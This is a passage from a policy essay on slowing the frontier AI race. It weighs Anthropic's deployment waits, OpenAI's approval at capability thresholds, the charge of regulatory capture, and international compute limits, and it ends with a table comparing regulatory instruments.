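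The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is some evidence of the positional externality, because it suggests that Anthropic would accept much more restraint if its rivals had to accept it too. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up. But Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says the wait may get longer, so caution about an untried rule could also explain some of the difference.

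Anthropic's six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. It applies to pre-training, the first main stage of building the next model, so it slows development as well as release.

A wait that applied equally to everyone would roughly preserve the order of the race. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If the law did the same, the leader would have to wait while a follower with a slightly weaker model would not. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so the law would have to count the total improvement since the last wait.

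### Approval before the next step

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) quotes its two principles: the limits should change over time, and developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A limit on capability would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. But Downes objects that limits which keep changing are no limits at all, and this is hard to answer until OpenAI says who would change them and on what evidence.

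Staged approval, in this form or in Amodei's, could make safety work a way for developers to get ahead. Without it, a developer can get ahead by skipping tests. If every developer needs approval to pass a threshold, the first to prove that its safeguards work moves ahead. Amodei thinks something similar already happens in hiring, where recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

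Developers may learn to pass the tests without making their systems safer. Approval also depends on the regulator's judgment, and companies will press for quick decisions when a rival has just received one. Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help only if the regulator could also refuse approval for as long as the evidence was inadequate.

### The charge of regulatory capture

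Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that protect them from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of testing and audits, but makers of small custom models cannot.

The argument about fixed costs is sound. Compliance costs of $50 million would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. However, a law can exempt small companies, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier models. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Exemptions have a drawback, because small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

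The charge fits a waiting period less well, because a wait delays the leading company and does nothing to stop a newcomer from entering. Amodei's position on state law is also unusual for the head of a company seeking protection, since large companies usually prefer one set of rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed a federal law that would override state rules on the specific safety matters it covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as now wanting federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. The rule on the industry's overall pace could still favour the leader, but nobody can judge that until Amodei or Congress proposes a specific limit.

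*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Amodei wants to keep liability but says that liability alone cannot ensure safety. The race models support Amodei on this point, since liability does not remove the gain from beating a rival.

### Limits that cross borders

Most international proposals focus more on institutions than on numbers. Belfield proposes starting with national rules that depend on how much compute a developer uses, including risk assessments and advance government approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then monitor those rules and help make them consistent between countries. Consistent rules would reduce developers' incentive to move abroad, but only among countries that joined.

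IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. The AI Futures Project would set a date instead of an amount of compute, delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under either approach, inspectors would still need a measurable limit to tell whether a country had complied.

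In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A limit based on an existing model is easy for the public to understand, but developers cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. Compute is a worse measure of danger, but a regulator can check it before training starts. A law could therefore use compute to decide which training runs need approval, and capability tests to decide which models developers may use.

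The table matches the main remedies to the parts of the problem they affect.

| Instrument | Contest for first place | Catastrophe risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to slow down | Ends if every close rival complies | Falls through delay | Cheating; outsiders have no say |
| Antitrust exemption | No direct effect | No direct effect | Permits agreements but cannot enforce them |
| Safety audits and standards | Little effect | Falls at any given speed | Developers may speed up in response |
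| Immediate publication of capability research | Ends if publication is complete | Falls through delay | Helps foreign rivals |
| Sharing the prize | Weakens | Falls if developers slow down | Ignores outsiders' losses |
| Liability or a tax on hazard | Continues unless the charge is very large | Developers count more of the harm | Nobody can pay for a global catastrophe |
| Compute tax | Weakens if the rate is high enough | Falls only if safety work keeps up | Relocation; hard to set the rate |
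| Equal compute cap for each developer | Shifts to algorithms and talent | Falls through delay | Better algorithms; new developers |
| Industry cap with tradable permits | Becomes a contest for permits | Falls if total compute drives the danger | One developer may buy most of the permits |
| Minimum share for safety research | No direct effect | Falls as knowledge grows | Needs a limit on capability research too |
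| Compute subsidy for one developer | Ends only if the subsidy is very large | May rise if the subsidy is small | Concentrates power |
| Wait before a new model aids research | Order stays roughly the same if all must wait | Falls most when models speed up research most | Developers may advance in small steps |
| Approval at capability thresholds | Rewards the first to prove its safeguards | Falls if the tests are reliable | Developers may learn to pass the tests |
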